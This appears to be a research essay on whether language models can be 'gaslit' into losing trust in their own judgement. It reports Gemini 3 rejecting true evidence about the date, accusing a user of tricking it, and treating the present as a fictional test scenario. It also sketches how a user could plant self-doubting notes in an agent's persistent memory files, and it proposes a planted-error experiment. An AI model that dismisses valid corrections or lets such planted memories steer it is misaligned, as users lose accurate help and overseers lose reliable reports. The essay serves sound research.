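A model that never backed down would get a perfect score on the gaslighting-negation tests, but it would also be impossible to correct. Something similar happened in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release and the model insisted that it was still 2024, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025).

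Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles and images from 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it" and dismissed his evidence as fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accused him of gaslighting. Its training data stopped in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

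These reports all retell one man's conversation, but *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case from another user, its writer, who asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent events. A summary of the model's reasoning showed it treating 2025 as the date of a "purely fictional scenario". A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* made the plausible guess that training models to resist malicious instructions might have caused this, because attackers often get a model to believe strange things about its situation.

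Gemini 3 was right that pictures and articles can be faked and that users sometimes lie, but it wrongly treated its own expectations as better evidence about the current date than anything Karpathy could show it. A test of self-trust should also detect this failure, by giving models true corrections as well as false ones. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* did this and found GPT-4o gullible about factual questions but reluctant to accept valid corrections about safety.

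### How long it takes

People usually lose trust in themselves gradually. In *A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting* (2025), the psychologists Willis Klein, Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz treat this loss as a kind of learning. The paper's preprint draws partly on prediction error minimisation, a theory that roughly holds that people learn by noticing when their expectations turn out to be wrong. We expect people we love to behave in certain ways, and a gaslighter creates situations that surprise us. Discover Magazine's *Gaslighters Take Over the Learning Process, Making Their Targets Question Themselves* explains that the gaslighter uses each surprise to teach the victim that she can't trust her own mind. Klein told McGill University that the victim needn't be especially vulnerable, "so long as they're trusting the wrong person".

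The framework is about people, but it helps in thinking about whether one conversation is long enough to wear down a model's trust in its own judgement. It is never long enough for a lasting effect, because the network carries nothing over into other conversations. But the number of lessons may matter more than how many months they span, and models learn very quickly from the text in front of them. A few examples can teach a model a new format, and a hundred turns of bad sums can make it worse at adding.

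The evidence about timing is mixed. Most of the damage often occurs in the first turn of an argument, which looks more like giving way than learning. Planting more errors has a larger effect, as one would expect if the model were learning from them, but it may be learning only the pattern of this transcript. Cases where models abandoned an answer late, after slowly losing confidence, are closer to what Klein and colleagues describe, though four turns is still a short exchange.

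An agent with stored memories could learn over a longer period. Ash, for example, can edit some files that its software adds to the model's input at every turn. If a user persuaded such an agent to write "I often misremember what people tell me" in one of them, it would read that sentence again the next day. The user could keep reinforcing the idea for weeks, and the agent would still have the note after he left.

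### The missing experiment

The existing studies mostly test whether a model gives up one claim or gets worse at one task. An experiment on self-trust would have to move from one subject to another. Researchers could start with a transcript of 40 answered arithmetic questions. The answers would be either all right or half wrong, and would appear under the model's name or another speaker's, such as Sam. In half of the versions, the user would occasionally remark that whoever gave the answers was becoming unreliable. This makes eight versions, all as close in length as possible.

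The researchers would then test the model on unrelated tasks, such as answering questions about a short story. They would record its accuracy and several measures of confidence, since a single measure can mislead. They could also let it pass any question to another assistant, to see whether it acts on its doubts.

Finally, the user would make new claims about the story, half of them true. A newcomer would make the same claims in a matching set of conversations. A model that had become more agreeable in general would give way to both the user and the newcomer, while one that had learned to defer to its accuser would give way mainly to the user.

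| Result on the unrelated tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More mistakes, whether the planted errors were Sam's or its own | It is imitating the text |
| More mistakes only after errors in its own name, with no loss of confidence | It is playing a careless assistant |
| Equal accuracy, but less confidence and more questions passed on, only after errors or criticism in its own name | It doubts itself |
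| More false claims accepted from the accuser than from the newcomer | It defers to the accuser |

Some loss of confidence would be reasonable, because a model that reads twenty wrong answers of its own has evidence that it is bad at arithmetic, and perhaps weak evidence that it is careless in general. To judge how much doubt is reasonable, the researchers could show a fresh copy of the model the same transcript, label the answers as another assistant's, and ask what share of questions about a short story that assistant would get right. If the copy predicted 85% and the criticised model predicted only 60% for itself, the criticised model would be doubting itself much more than the copy's estimate justified.

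Researchers should also run every test with and without reasoning. They should wait until the end to ask whether the model suspected that anyone had altered its turns, because asking earlier might make it suspicious. Even clear evidence of self-doubt would not settle whether the model had been wronged.

The versions with correct answers and false criticism may be the most revealing. In these, the user keeps telling a competent assistant that it is unreliable, with no forged errors to support the claim. If that did as much damage as criticism backed by planted mistakes, editing the history would add little, and anyone who can chat with the model could do the same damage.
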